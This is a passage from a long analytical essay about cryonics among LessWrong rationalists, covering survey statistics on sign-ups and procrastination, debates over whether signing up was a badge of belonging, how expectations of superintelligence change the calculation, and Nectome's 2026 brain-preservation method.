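This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the world's people cannot afford cryonics or live far from any provider. Gillett and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,100 people with arrangements worldwide. A more cautious estimate assumes that all of them lived in the United States, which would make the American rate about one in 100,000. The LessWrong rate of 1.8% would still be nearly 2,000 times as high.

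Some of that remaining difference comes from who read LessWrong rather than from the site itself. Its readers were mostly young men, and many worked with computers, a group more open to cryonics than most. Readers who found the subject tedious may also have been less willing to fill in a long questionnaire, and nobody checked the answers against providers' records. But these problems would have to inflate the rate enormously to explain a factor of 2,000.

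Even so, in every LessWrong survey with a published count, at least 95% of respondents had no cryonics contract. In 2016, 14% of those who answered a question about the site's philosophy named cryonics as a major frustration.

### How common was cryocrastination?

From 2012, the surveys separated people still thinking about cryonics from those who wanted it but had not got around to signing up. In 2012, 2013 and 2014, about four people were putting it off for every one who had signed up. In the Astral Codex Ten survey, the ratio of people who planned to sign up to those who had was almost the same.

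Another 126 respondents in 2014 wanted cryonics but said it was unavailable in their area. This was a real obstacle for some, but distance alone did not prevent a contract, since Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong had all signed up with American providers while working in Oxford. If these 126 are counted, 462 respondents wanted cryonics in 2014 and only 64 of them (14%) had arranged it.

A survey records people's status only on the day they take it. Some who were putting off signing up must have done so later, but there is little sign that many did. The share with contracts stayed at about 4% from 2011 to 2014, and it should have risen if a large part of the waiting group had completed the paperwork each year. But turnover weakens this inference. Only 39% of respondents in 2013 said they had taken an earlier survey, so new readers could have hidden a rise among those who stayed.

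Delay also matters less for this group than for most, because half the respondents in 2014 were 26 or younger. Someone that age who waits five years before signing up will probably just pay a higher insurance premium, though the risk is that they keep waiting.

### The puzzle of 2013

In the 2012 survey, Alexander noticed that people who had been on LessWrong for years were less confident in cryonics than newcomers, but far more likely to have signed up. The same pattern appeared in 2013.

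He defined newcomers as people with less than six months in the community and no karma, the points that members earn when others vote for their posts and comments. Experienced members had more than two years in the community and over 1,000 karma. The 93 newcomers averaged 1.3 months in the community, and the 134 experienced members averaged 4.5 years.

| 2013 survey | Newcomers | Experienced members |
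|---|---|---|
| Average chance of revival | 21% | 15% |
| Signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Did not want to sign up | 48% | 25% |

Alexander thought this answered a common criticism of rationalists, that they must be gullible because they sign up for cryonics even though it probably won't work. If gullibility were the reason, the people most likely to sign up should also have been the most confident that it would work.

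He proposed that experienced members were better at acting on long odds, and illustrated this with a badly designed lottery. It sells ten tickets at $1 each and pays $1 million to one of them, so each ticket is worth $100,000 on average. One man works this out but doesn't buy a ticket, because of the common view that only fools play lotteries. Another does the same sum and buys all ten. The second man could even believe that there were more tickets, and so worse odds, than the first man did, and still be right to buy.

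Alexander argued that time on LessWrong made people less confident in cryonics but taught them to act on a small chance of a very large gain. He called this skill "taking ideas seriously" and warned that it can be dangerous, since someone who easily falls for bad arguments is safer ignoring them. A reader later noted that Alexander no longer endorses the argument.

The gap in sign-ups between newcomers and experienced members is too large to be luck. If newcomers had signed up at the experienced members' rate of 13%, the chance of finding none among 93 would be about two in a million. The gap in confidence is much less certain. Alexander called it marginally significant, and in 2012 it was only three percentage points, 15% against 12%.

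Earlier surveys do not show a steady loss of confidence either. Longer-standing members were more likely to believe in cryonics in 2009 but less likely to in *2011 Survey Results*, though Alexander warned that the 2011 result might be a fluke. In 2012 he found no relationship between time in the community and belief in cryonics across all respondents. One reader who analysed 822 of the 2011 responses found that committed members gave fewer estimates above 50% but no more estimates below 10%. Experience may therefore have made the most enthusiastic people less enthusiastic without making many people dismissive.

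### Porter's objection

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, suspected that the averages were misleading. He asked what experienced members who had signed up believed, compared with those who had not. Another reader calculated the averages for members with at least 1,000 karma. The 18 who had signed up gave cryonics an average 26% chance of working, and the 105 who had not gave it 12%.

Porter concluded that believers signed up for cryonics and sceptics mostly didn't, rather than that a single group was both more sceptical and more willing to sign up. This split could produce Alexander's result.

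| Invented group | People | Chance each person gives | Signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Experienced believers | 20 | 35% | 20 |
| Experienced sceptics | 80 | 10% | 0 |
| All experienced members | 100 | 15% on average | 20 |

In this example, experienced members are less confident on average, yet more of them have signed up. Everyone follows the same rule, signing up if they put the chance that cryonics will work above 30%. Experience has divided people into two camps but hasn't taught anyone to act on long odds.

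Porter's objection shows that Alexander's averages cannot prove his theory, but it does not refute the theory, because the actual newcomers gave differing estimates. A quarter of all respondents to the 2013 survey gave cryonics a chance of 33% or more. If newcomers were at all similar, perhaps twenty of them were as confident as the typical experienced member with a contract, and none had signed up.

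Porter's own comparison also combines members with very different estimates. Of the 105 experienced members without contracts, 29 wanted cryonics but had put it off or could not get it locally, and their average estimate was 32%. The other 76 averaged only about 4%. On average, those 29 were the most confident group of experienced members.

These numbers give Alexander some support, since experienced members did seem better at following through. Of the 47 experienced members in this sample who wanted cryonics, 18 (38%) had signed up, compared with 66 out of 450 (15%) in the survey as a whole.

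They had also had much more time to arrange the paperwork and insurance, which can take a while. The average newcomer had discovered the site less than six weeks earlier. Some newcomers must have already known about cryonics, but many probably did not.

Age could explain why newcomers were more hopeful but less likely to have a contract. In 2014, respondents under 26 gave a median chance of 12%, and older ones 7%, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation. Younger people also tend to have less money and less reason to buy life insurance. If newcomers were younger, as seems likely, both differences would appear even if LessWrong had taught nobody anything. Alexander's comparison did not adjust for age.

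### Gwern's pooled analysis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern tried to settle the question in *LessWrong and cryonics*, which combines 3,920 responses from the five surveys between 2009 and 2014. Alexander had compared only two extreme groups, whereas Gwern used the full range of karma scores and a scale of attitudes to cryonics from firm refusal to a completed contract.

| Relationship | Correlation |
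|---|---|
| Estimated chance of revival and attitude to signing up | 0.27 |
| Karma and attitude to signing up | 0.06 |
| Karma and estimated chance of revival | −0.04 |

As Alexander saw, people with more karma were slightly keener on signing up and slightly less confident of revival. But karma accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in either, as measured by the squared correlation. Belief in revival accounted for more of the variation in attitudes to signing up, though still only about 7.5%.

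These figures may understate the true relationships. Most people had no karma while one had 15,000, and simple correlations work poorly on such lopsided data. A probability scale also makes 0.1% and 0.001% look almost the same, although one is a hundred times the other. In addition, 36% of respondents had skipped at least one of the three questions, which left 2,517 people. If confident or experienced members were more likely to answer, the result would be biased.

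Gwern also plotted the estimates against karma. As karma rose, they seemed to converge on a chance of roughly one in ten. This counts against Porter's description of experienced members as divided into believers and sceptics. But few people had high karma, and a small group tends to show a narrower range of estimates even when its members disagree as much as those of a larger one. Gwern's code also drops everyone who answered 100%, which removes some of the most extreme optimists from the graph.

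A better test would check directly whether experience affects signing up only by changing what people believe, or also by making them more likely to act on a given belief, as Alexander proposed. Gwern wrote code to compare these two explanations but did not publish a result.

Even a clear result would not have shown that LessWrong changed anyone's mind about cryonics. People who found the idea ridiculous may have left the site early, so those still there after four years had liked it from the start. Others may have copied their friends, or signed up for cryonics before joining the site. To separate learning from selection, someone would have to follow the same people for years, including those who left, but the LessWrong surveys only covered people who responded.

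### Why belief was not enough

In the 2023 survey, belief and action were again only loosely connected. Respondents answered the same question about an average person frozen today, assuming no catastrophe.

| Attitude to cryonics in 2023 | Median chance of revival |
|---|---|
| Signed up | 17.5% |
| Putting it off | 30% |
| Considering it | 10% |
| Not interested | 5% |

As in 2013, people who were putting off signing up were more confident that cryonics would work than those who had signed up. Perhaps signing up leads people to read about freezing damage and bankrupt providers, which lowers their estimates. The group putting it off may also be younger, and younger people are more optimistic. Or a high estimate may be easy to give when no money depends on it. So few people had signed up that the difference could also be partly due to chance.

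More surprisingly, uninterested people gave cryonics a 5% chance of working, although Hanson's price calculation makes it worth buying at 0.8%. Their estimate assumed no catastrophe, but allowing for one only reduces it to 4%, since the median respondent in 2014 saw an 80% chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a disaster killing more than 90% of people. These people must have valued a revived life much less than Hanson does, or had other objections. Some may have given a round number without thinking about what it implied.

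The Astral Codex Ten survey asked people for their main reason against signing up. Thirty-two percent chose the lack of scientific evidence, 24% the cost, and 15% the fear of being revived in a bad condition or situation. Another 7% chose the trouble of arranging it, and fewer than 2% the fear of being ostracized.

That last figure seems to contradict Hanson's view that people avoid cryonics because they are afraid of looking strange, but people may not notice or admit such a fear. When the survey asked respondents to imagine that their five closest friends or relatives had signed up, 78% said they would be at least a little more interested. Similarly, in the survey by Gillett and colleagues, only 5% gave social stigma as a reason for not having signed up, but 29% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if their loved ones did.

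Hanson's theory predicts this, because cryonics seems less strange when your friends have signed up. But another possible reason is that friends who sign up might be there when you wake. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, the most common worry about cryonics was being revived without loved ones, chosen by 45%.

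## Was signing up a sign of belonging?

An identity marker is a belief or practice by which members of a group recognize one another and outsiders recognize the group. If signing up for cryonics was a marker among rationalists, we would expect them to have praised people who signed up and pressured those who didn't, and outsiders to have associated the group with signing up. There is some evidence of each, but most of it concerns taking cryonics seriously, which people could do without signing up.

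### Praise for people who signed up

In *Normal Cryonics*, his account of the Florida gathering, Yudkowsky called signing up "an intense filter for Conscientiousness". The paperwork was mildly tedious and there was "no peer pressure" to finish it, so he thought at most one in ten people who understood the idea signed up. He suggested to Bill Faloon, a veteran cryonicist, that twice as many people had probably died while planning to sign up as cryonics organizations had ever preserved, and Faloon replied that it was "way more than that".

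This is clearly praise, but Yudkowsky wrote that there was no peer pressure, so his friends probably did not yet expect one another to sign up. Steve Harris, the doctor who blamed the "creep factor", also doubted that conscientiousness explained much, since far more people manage to do their own taxes than sign up for cryonics.

The older cryonicists paid for travel to the gathering only for young people who had signed up. They presumably wanted to meet these guests because preserved people need someone younger to look after them. Yudkowsky thought the free travel was why the guests seemed so ordinary. But the organizers were cryonicists, and nobody had to be a rationalist to attend. LessWrong members were still posting about such gatherings in 2011 and 2013.

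The next day Yudkowsky published a sequel, *That Magical Click* (2010), about a conversation in Florida. He had said there was no magic in the universe, and a woman objected that science still doesn't understand many things. He began his usual reply, that ignorance is a fact about a person's mind, not about the world. She interrupted to say that in that case the idea of magic wasn't even consistent.

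He called this a "click", which he defined as following a very short chain of reasoning that most other people get wrong in a way that is hard to correct. People could click on the view that life is better than death, on cryonics, or on the intelligence explosion, in which a self-improving AI rapidly becomes far more capable. He believed that people who clicked on one idea were more likely than average to click on another, and named Vassar as a "superclicker". His best guess was that such people are bad at holding contradictory beliefs, and so take everything they believe at face value.

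Yudkowsky also admitted that he had once distrusted people who needed persuading about the intelligence explosion. He changed his mind only after realizing he had missed an equally obvious answer in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. His admission was about AI, not cryonics, but it shows that quick agreement had affected whom he trusted.

The evidence for the click as a theory of minds is weak. It came from a few conversations at one event, and someone who quickly accepts a bad idea presumably has the same experience. In LessWrong's 2014 survey, belief in cryonics poorly predicted whether people shared MIRI's worries about AI, which supports the theory only slightly at best. The theory also hardly allows for people declining cryonics for sensible reasons. Yudkowsky wondered whether people who failed to click had "at least one extra insanity gear" running when they heard about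 cryonics.

His own account suggests that the young cryonicists had not signed up to join his circle. Typically they had seen a film involving cryonics, searched the internet for the real thing, and found Alcor. One woman had heard about cryonics on television as a small girl. Her mother laughed and promised not to object if she still wanted it when she was older, but objected when she signed up.

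### Pressure on parents, friends and wives

The harshest pressure on people who had not signed up was Yudkowsky's remark about "lousy" parents, but some pressure was gentler. In the comments on *Normal Cryonics*, a LessWrong member called Alicorn wrote that she kept failing to persuade her friends, and asked who had already signed up and wanted to be her friend. Someone soon volunteered. Alicorn did not think less of the friends she had, but she was afraid of waking up without them and wanted to know at least one person who might be there.

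Many cryonicists felt more pressure from people who wanted them to stop. Former Alcor president Mike Darwin (also known as Mike Federowicz) and two other cryonicists, Chana and Aschwin de Wolf, described what they called the "hostile wife" phenomenon in *Is That What Love is?* (2008). They knew prominent cryonicists who hid their activities from their wives, and others who had been forced to choose between cryonics and a relationship.

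The complaint went back at least to 1968, when Ettinger told his readers, "Divorce your wife if she will not cooperate." Four decades later, the three authors quoted another cryonicist's advice, "You can get another wife, but you can't get another life."

Their main evidence was a log that Darwin kept from 1978 to 1986, which they admit is neither objective nor rigorous. It lists 91 people in cases where, by his account, a hostile wife or girlfriend had prevented, reduced or ended a man's involvement. He started it partly because two talented recruits had left a new cryonics group in Indiana after their wives objected. Darwin recorded only conflicts, so the log can't show what share of wives were hostile. He was also an official of the organizations whose members' wives he was judging.

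One of his formative experiences shows how differently the two sides might have told these stories. Curtis Henderson, president of the Cryonics Society of New York, used to let the society's vice-president, Gillian Cummings, sleep on a couch at his house, because the storage building where she otherwise slept was unheated. In 1972 his wife demanded that he give up cryonics, and left with their son when he refused. Henderson feared his wife would accuse him of infidelity, so he told Cummings not to stay. Cummings spent the night at the storage building and was found dead the next day, with her keys in the ignition of her car and the petrol tank empty. Henderson thought his wife's hostility had contributed to the death, though he also felt guilty.

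Darwin and colleagues listed many reasons for the hostility. Life insurance money goes to the cryonics organization instead of the widow. Wives are embarrassed, fear that other people will shun the family, or resent the time that cryonics takes up. Some religious wives said they worried about separation in the afterlife, but Darwin thought they were really bothered by the idea of a revived husband with a new wife. The fear of losing a husband to another cryonicist was realistic. Fred and Linda Chamberlain, Alcor's founders, each left a partner after meeting on the organizing committee of a cryonics conference.

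The authors also suggested that cryonics needs risk-taking and original thought of a kind found mainly in men. They relied on a book that ranks the great achievements of history and an experiment in which men and women searched a space differently. Neither deals with how people react to a spouse's plans for after death. Alcor did have 667 male members and 198 female members at the time, and the authors wrote that many of the women had joined at the urging of a husband or boyfriend. But among the younger people in Florida, Yudkowsky heard women say they had persuaded their husbands as often as he heard the reverse.

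Two years later, Kerry Howley's article about Robin Hanson and Peggy Jackson brought the pattern to a much larger audience. It originally ran in The New York Times Magazine as "Until Cryonics Do We Part", according to Discover's *Freezing your head may anger your wife*. In The Week's reprint, Howley calls the couple "practically a cliché" within their subculture. Jackson objected that Hanson's plan was selfish, not that the science was wrong.

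Some people close to the rationalists found it hard to accept this as a real difference in values. Michael Anissimov, who was the Singularity Institute's media director, attributed wives' hostility to "gender differences in enthusiasm towards science". The New Atlantis replied that Jackson seemed as curious and well informed as her husband, so enthusiasm for science could not explain their disagreement. A LessWrong post, *Why do respectable women want dead husbands*, considered the usual explanations and found none satisfying. It also warned any future hostile wives "how deeply I disrespect them", in case social disapproval was the cause.

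This is real social pressure, but it was aimed at people who obstructed someone else's cryonics plans. A wife who did not want cryonics for herself but let her husband have it would have escaped the criticism. Not every supporter of life extension shared the attitude. Fight Aging!'s *The Hostile Wife Phenomenon in Cryonics* (2008) said that the original article read like "a refugee from the 1960s".

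The pattern also suggests that cryonics was a poor marker of group identity. People normally display such markers, but some of these men hid their involvement at home. Alcor members wear a bracelet, but its purpose is to tell medical staff what to do in an emergency.

### What outsiders noticed

Outsiders connected Yudkowsky with cryonics. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Scott Alexander defended him against a critic and counted four main charges, including that Yudkowsky is certain cryonics will work. The others concerned quantum mechanics, his impatience with philosophers, and diet. RationalWiki's mocking article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* mentions his "overweening interest in cryonics". Both pieces are about one man, and cryonics is only one item on Alexander's list, so they do not show that outsiders recognized ordinary LessWrong members by it.

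Some members worried that ideas like this would make people dismiss warnings about AI. One reader of the "lousy parent" passage thought Yudkowsky's writing on cryonics might attract very rational people to work with him, but would probably make him less effective at warning other AI projects. The reader thought the warnings could do more good than the recruiting.

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in mathematics, argued that people who hear one claim they find incredible tend to distrust everything else the speaker supports. The student had met many clever people who ought to have cared about existential risk but had been put off by Yudkowsky's claims, especially those about his own importance. The student suspected that giving money to the Singularity Institute made a catastrophe more likely, and advised donors to hold back until its staff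 were more careful. In 2014 the student added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the criticisms no longer applied.

The post did not mention cryonics, but several commenters did. One complained that LessWrong kept returning to a few subjects, such as cryonics and AI, that had little to do with rationality. Another answered that a site about clear thinking needs subjects that people dismiss by reflex, but agreed that the same few came up too often.

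A third commenter checked LessWrong against two lists that researchers use to identify cults. The commenter counted two things against the site: many people had signed up for cryonics on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson, and members were asked to imagine a future without the friends and relatives who had not signed up. Someone else replied that they, like most people who posted on the site, had not signed up, and that readers had given criticism of cryonics high scores.

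### Dissent inside the group

The reply was right about the numbers, because so few members had contracts that signing up cannot have been a condition of membership. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, 252 people named cryonics as a major frustration in the 2016 survey, more than five times as many as had signed up.

Signing up could still have marked an inner circle even if few members did it, much as a nun's habit marks strong commitment among Catholics. In the 2013 survey, experienced members were far more likely than newcomers to have contracts, which fits this idea. But if members admired people for signing up, those people should also have earned more karma, and Gwern found almost no link between karma and enthusiasm for cryonics.

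Criticism also came from insiders. In May 2010 an intern at the Singularity Institute answered *Normal Cryonics* with a post that drew 420 comments. The intern was disturbed that members had begun to treat signing up as obviously correct, like continental drift. The intern argued that people could reasonably prefer to give the money to charity, have a different view of personal identity, or not care about living in the far future. Calling such people irrational would not persuade them, the intern added, and might hurt those who already struggled to be accepted.

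Members received this post well. It scored 79, close to the 89 for *That Magical Click*. The August post that recommended charity over cryonics scored only 9, so dissent was not always popular.

The intern also qualified the objection in a footnote, agreeing that most people make a serious mistake by rejecting cryonics without careful thought, even if their decision happens to be right. Members could therefore disagree about whether to sign up and still share the view that a sensible person would consider the question carefully. Holding that view was a much better sign of belonging to the group than having a cryonics contract.

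In *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational* (October 2012), Yudkowsky warned against membership tests of this kind. He began with the novelist Ayn Rand, who decided that a friend could never be her soulmate because he liked Richard Strauss's music. To avoid the same mistake, Yudkowsky wanted rationalists to define themselves by their methods of thinking rather than by conclusions many of them happened to share. He thought someone who cared about the methods should be welcome even after reaching different conclusions.

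His examples were diets, potassium supplements and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. He did not mention cryonics, but by his rule a careful thinker who turns it down belongs as much as anyone. He also called it "really wacky" to believe that personal identity follows individual particles, and grouped this belief with Mormonism as a sign of some flaw in a person's reasoning. He was less sure how much such a flaw reveals about the rest of someone's thinking. The view that identity does not follow particles is one philosophical premise that supports cryonics, so accepting or rejecting it could still count slightly for or against a person.

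By December 2025, refusing cryonics was unremarkable on LessWrong. In *I will not sign up for cryonics*, one user thought it was a good idea and could afford it, at about $30 a month, but saw little difference between dying in 60 years and dying in 10,000. Some commenters asked whether dying that afternoon would make no difference either. One wanted to live as long as possible but had no plans to sign up. No commenter suggested that the user did not belong.

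### Why some members signed up

Biologists and social scientists call an act a "costly signal" if it convinces others because an insincere person would not accept the sacrifice it requires. Den Otter had this in mind in 1999 when he told the Extropians that signing up showed a willingness to pay for their philosophy. In *On the unpopularity of cryonics*, Darwin guessed that someone who joins Alcor at 35 and chooses whole-body preservation gives up between $500,000 and $750,000 over a lifetime, including lost returns on the money. He also listed the risk of ridicule, isolation and trouble at home.

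But the low correlation between signing up and karma suggests that LessWrong users did little to reward the signal. Signing up was also a weaker signal for young members, who could do it for far less than Darwin's figure. Yudkowsky, for example, had signed up for $300 a year.

Alicorn's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether signing up was a signal. She chose the Cryonics Institute because Yudkowsky had. A critic concluded that she mainly wanted to show allegiance, arguing that anyone interested in the result would compare providers and would not need to sign up before about age 45. She answered that people easily put off cryonics for years, so she had decided quickly and relied on someone whose judgment she trusted. Many members were putting it off, so her explanation is at least as plausible as the critic's.

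Yudkowsky himself saw signing up as closer to a test of whether people act on their beliefs. This explains why so many people who wanted cryonics never arranged it, which costly signalling does not. It also fits the survey finding that experienced members who wanted cryonics were more likely than others to have signed up.

Signing up is an unreliable test of whether people act on their beliefs, however. Vassar, the "superclicker" who put his money into existential risk instead, was acting on his beliefs and would have failed. So would someone who stays out of cryonics for the sake of a marriage, or who sees no value in living another 10,000 years. Passing also proves little, because a person can sign up by copying a friend.

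The founders' interest in cryonics best explains why the subject was so prominent in the first place. The Brain Preservation Foundation thought LessWrong's readers knew so much about cryonics because Yudkowsky and Hanson had promoted it in public. In *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational*, Yudkowsky described how habits spread among rationalists. He had bought five-toed shoes after seeing two friends wear them, and gave them up when they did not suit him. He thought such imitation was useful because other rationalists were better than most people at filtering out bad ideas. He also wrote that people find it easier to be unusual when enough others around them are unusual in the same way.

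Cryonics could spread in the same way, and it may have spread most easily among people with no expert knowledge of the brain. In the 2016 survey, members who worked with computers were more interested than average, while those in biology, neuroscience and statistics were less interested. But programmers may have liked the idea before they read LessWrong, so the difference does not prove that they were deferring to anyone.

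Cryonicists had once considered a much stronger kind of influence, selling cryonics as part of a cult. In a comment on LessWrong, Darwin recalled discussing the idea with others in the 1970s. He had little doubt that it would win many converts, and said the question was whether they should do it. He had belonged to a cult himself in 1974 and 1975, which he got into because Alcor's founders thought its guru would require cryonics of every follower. Alcor was tiny at the time, so the prospect of new members would have been attractive.

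Darwin's comment does not name the group, and another reader asked whether he meant the followers of Andrew Galambos, the founder of the Free Enterprise Institute. Darwin stressed that he was not calling LessWrong a cult and knew almost nothing about it. He thought cryonics would not become popular until people's values changed, because he saw its failure as a symptom of a culture that did not value survival enough.

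His story shows what cryonicists thought a real requirement would look like. A guru who could impose cryonics on his followers would presumably have signed up most of them. Yudkowsky and Hanson had only arguments and their own example, and few of their readers signed up.

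## Does cryonics still make sense to people who expect superintelligence soon?

The usual case for cryonics assumes that a preserved person will wait for decades while the world carries on. By 2025, many people on LessWrong expected AI to transform the world much sooner, and perhaps to kill everyone. In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, Martin Randall (2025) asked whether rationalists had rethought cryonics in light of these expectations. On LessWrong, a cached thought is a conclusion that someone keeps repeating without checking whether the reasons for it still hold.

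Randall had noticed that Yudkowsky, who once called parents lousy for not signing up their children, said less about cryonics as his p(doom) rose (the probability he gives to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity). When Yudkowsky did mention cryonics, he said that signing up was a better idea than rushing to build a machine-made paradise. Randall thought cryonics could still be the right choice for some people. But he had expected it to become rarer and some supporters to change their minds publicly, and he had seen neither happen.

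Such a decline would be hard to detect. Only 2% to 4% of LessWrong's survey respondents had ever signed up, and no recent survey is large enough to show a small drop. One person who replied to Randall thought cryonics had never been very prominent on the site, perhaps because most members are young and death feels far away. Another checked Google searches for "cryonics" and found them about level.

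### How AI changes the odds

Cryonics can protect people from their own deaths but not from human extinction. If an AI wiped out humanity, it would probably destroy the storage tanks too, and even if it didn't, nobody would be left to refill them. LessWrong's surveys asked people to leave this risk out when estimating the chance of revival, so someone who answered 10% but has a p(doom) of 60% should act on a chance of about 4%.

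Early superintelligence would also shorten the wait for revival, which would reduce the danger that worries Hanson most, the failure of the organization storing the body. If revival comes in ten years instead of eighty, the organization has far less time to go bankrupt. One reply to Randall made this point. A reasonable objection, also in Randall's thread, is that rapid change makes society less stable, so each of those ten years might be more dangerous than an ordinary one.

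An invented example shows how the two effects can pull against each other. Suppose that storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that a preserved person is revived only if storage lasts and the world turns out well. With a wait of 80 years and a 50% chance of a good outcome, the chance of revival is

0.99⁸⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 22%.

With a wait of 10 years and a 20% chance of a good outcome, it is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.2 ≈ 18%.

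The shorter wait doubles the chance that storage lasts, from 45% to 90%, but this does not quite make up for the worse outlook. The answer depends heavily on how reliable the storage is.

| Invented yearly risk of storage failure | 80-year wait, 50% chance of a good outcome | 10-year wait, 20% chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% |

Someone who distrusts cryonics organizations could therefore become more hopeful about cryonics while becoming more pessimistic about AI. The example assumes that the brain was preserved well enough. It also leaves out a superintelligence's greater skill at repairing damage, which would favour the shorter wait.

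These figures apply to someone who is about to die. A healthy 30-year-old has perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of dying in the next ten years. If AI cures ageing or kills everyone by then, that person will almost certainly never use a cryonics contract.

But insurers know that young people rarely die, and they charge accordingly. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at MIRI, pays about $250 a year for a policy that will give Alcor $250,000 if he dies before 2042, according to his essay *Nectome* (2026). Over ten years that is $2,500, plus Alcor's membership fees. Using Hanson's figures of $7 million for a life and 5% for the chance that cryonics works, a 1.5% chance of needing it makes ten years of cover worth

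0.015 × 0.05 × $7,000,000 ≈ $5,250.

Cryonics offers young people only a small benefit, but their insurance is also cheap, so the decision may depend on the fees and the trouble of signing up. Paying for lifelong cover makes much less sense for someone who expects ageing to end within ten years.

One person who replied to Randall had written a script to compare the costs and benefits of signing up. When they changed the date at which medicine starts to outpace ageing to 2030, signing up was not worth it at any age. Adding a 40% risk of extinction before 2035 did not change this. In the script, people live for about 4,000 years once ageing ends, and the chance of revival stays at 5%, with no increase for powerful AI. The result is easy to believe for a 30-year-old but harder to believe for an 85-year-old, who could easily die before 2030 and, if signed up, would then have a chance at those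 4,000 years.

### Why a pessimist might sign up anyway

A high p(doom) also changes the value of other uses of the money. Someone in Randall's thread argued that people who don't expect to reach old age have less reason to save for retirement, so they can more easily spare money for cryonics. Another commenter replied that cryonics loses value just as a pension does, and that the money should go on holidays or time off work, which are worth having even if the world ends. The first person answered that they already spent about as much on enjoying themselves as they usefully could. The argument for holidays is right for most people, who could easily find a use for the money.

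Harms considers the question at more length in *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* (2026), which Nectome, a brain-preservation company, paid him to write. He describes four possible futures. If AI soon brings a utopia, young people will probably be fine without cryonics, but his 90-year-old grandmother may not live to see it. If AI kills everyone, preservation fails along with almost every other long-term plan. If progress slows, the ordinary arguments for cryonics apply. He thinks the most likely future is a confused mixture of the other three, in which it is still worth saving whoever can be saved.

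He accepts that anyone who could significantly reduce the risk from AI for the price of a preservation should do that instead, much as Yudkowsky argued in 2000. But he thinks most people have no such opportunity, and so should compare cryonics with spending the money on a bigger house or a trip abroad.

Harms's most personal reason is that arranging for preservation eased a worry. Part of him does not really believe that AI will change everything, and expects him and his wife to grow old in a world much like this one. That part used to push him towards burdensome diets that might extend his life. Once he had arranged for preservation, he felt less of this pressure and could concentrate on his work. This is a good reason for Harms, but the benefit would be the same if cryonics had no chance of success, as long as he believed it had one.

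Harms also mentions that an AI might destroy humanity but keep the preserved people, either out of interest in its own history or to sell them to aliens, though he puts little hope in this. The prospect of such an AI also makes the old fear of waking in a bad future harder to dismiss, because Hanson's reassurance was about how future humans would treat the people they revived. Nectome offers to cremate its clients if they seem likely to fall into the wrong hands, but someone would have to recognize the danger in time and still be free to act.

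### Nectome and the twelve-minute limit

Much of the renewed interest in 2026 centred on Nectome. Aurelia Song, its founder, developed the original method with Gregory Fahy, the cryobiologist who had criticized Merkle's repair plan. They were trying to stop cryoprotectants from drawing water out of the brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Setting standards for brain preservation quality* reports that the brains of cryonics patients have shrunk by 30% to 50%. The shrinkage may hide torn nerve fibres, and nobody can tell from the images whether it does.

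Song and Fahy first fixed the tissue chemically with an aldehyde. It could then tolerate a slow increase in cryoprotectant, which avoided most of the shrinkage. The method won the foundation's prize for a small mammal's brain in 2016, with a rabbit, and its prize for a large one in 2018, with a pig. The prizes required a traceable brain, meaning one in which someone with an electron microscope could follow every connection back to the cells it came from. The judges checked samples from many parts of the brain, since no one can yet image a whole one at that level of detail.

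Nectome introduced itself to the public the same year, and its founders described their procedure as "100% fatal" (Fortune, 2018). Sam Altman, then an investor and now the head of OpenAI, said he assumed that his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. Nectome had collected more than $200,000 in deposits when the MIT Media Lab ended its contract with the company, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

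The prize-winning procedure has to start while the heart is still beating, so that pumps can take over from it without interruption. The law does not allow this for people. Song spent the next seven years on a version that could begin after death, and announced it in March 2026. In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) calls it a "non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics", because she wants customers to be confident that it works instead of betting on a small chance.

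She found that the procedure must start within twelve minutes of death. Once blood stops flowing, the smallest vessels in the brain begin to close and clot, and after that no pump can push chemicals through them. She had hoped for two hours, which would have let her work with ordinary hospices, but her best result with a donated human body shows why she gave up on that. The man had died of ALS at 46, and she began about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions of his brain received no fixative. Hayworth, who started the foundation's prize, looked at images from one of the better regions and did not think its neural connections could be traced.

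Twelve minutes is too short for a team to respond to an unexpected death, so Nectome accepts only clients whose deaths are planned. They must be terminally ill and use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs that the patient takes. Oregon allows this for people from other states. Two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient must usually wait fifteen days between the first and last requests. The client would then come with their family to a house in Oregon, drink the drugs in something like a living room, and go into surgery next door as soon as a nurse had pronounced them dead.

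Afterwards the body should keep for months at room temperature, long enough for an open-casket funeral. Nectome plans to store it at −32°C, which an industrial freezer can reach without liquid nitrogen. This is close to what Hanson wanted from chemical fixation.

Song has shown that the method preserves the connections between cells, and most neuroscientists think long-term memories depend mainly on these. But no one has yet read a memory from a preserved brain, and the new version has produced its best results in animals. Song therefore goes further than her evidence when she writes that the method preserves everything a future technology would need to revive someone.

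### Critch's rat

Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed to test the new method before recommending funding for it. The fund grew out of Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy and also supports MIRI. Song describes the test in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026).

Critch went to Nectome's laboratory in Vancouver, Washington, and watched Song give a rat a blood thinner and then a simulated assisted death. Song waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to simulate the time surgery on a person would take, then pumped in chemicals for about nine hours. She cut the brain in half and put one half in a freezer at −32°C and the other in an oven at 60°C for twelve hours. She considers the time in the oven equivalent to at least a week at room temperature.

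The next day Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and sent them to a microscopy laboratory in Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that the brain was traceable and that the heated half was almost as good as the frozen one. He recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome has received.

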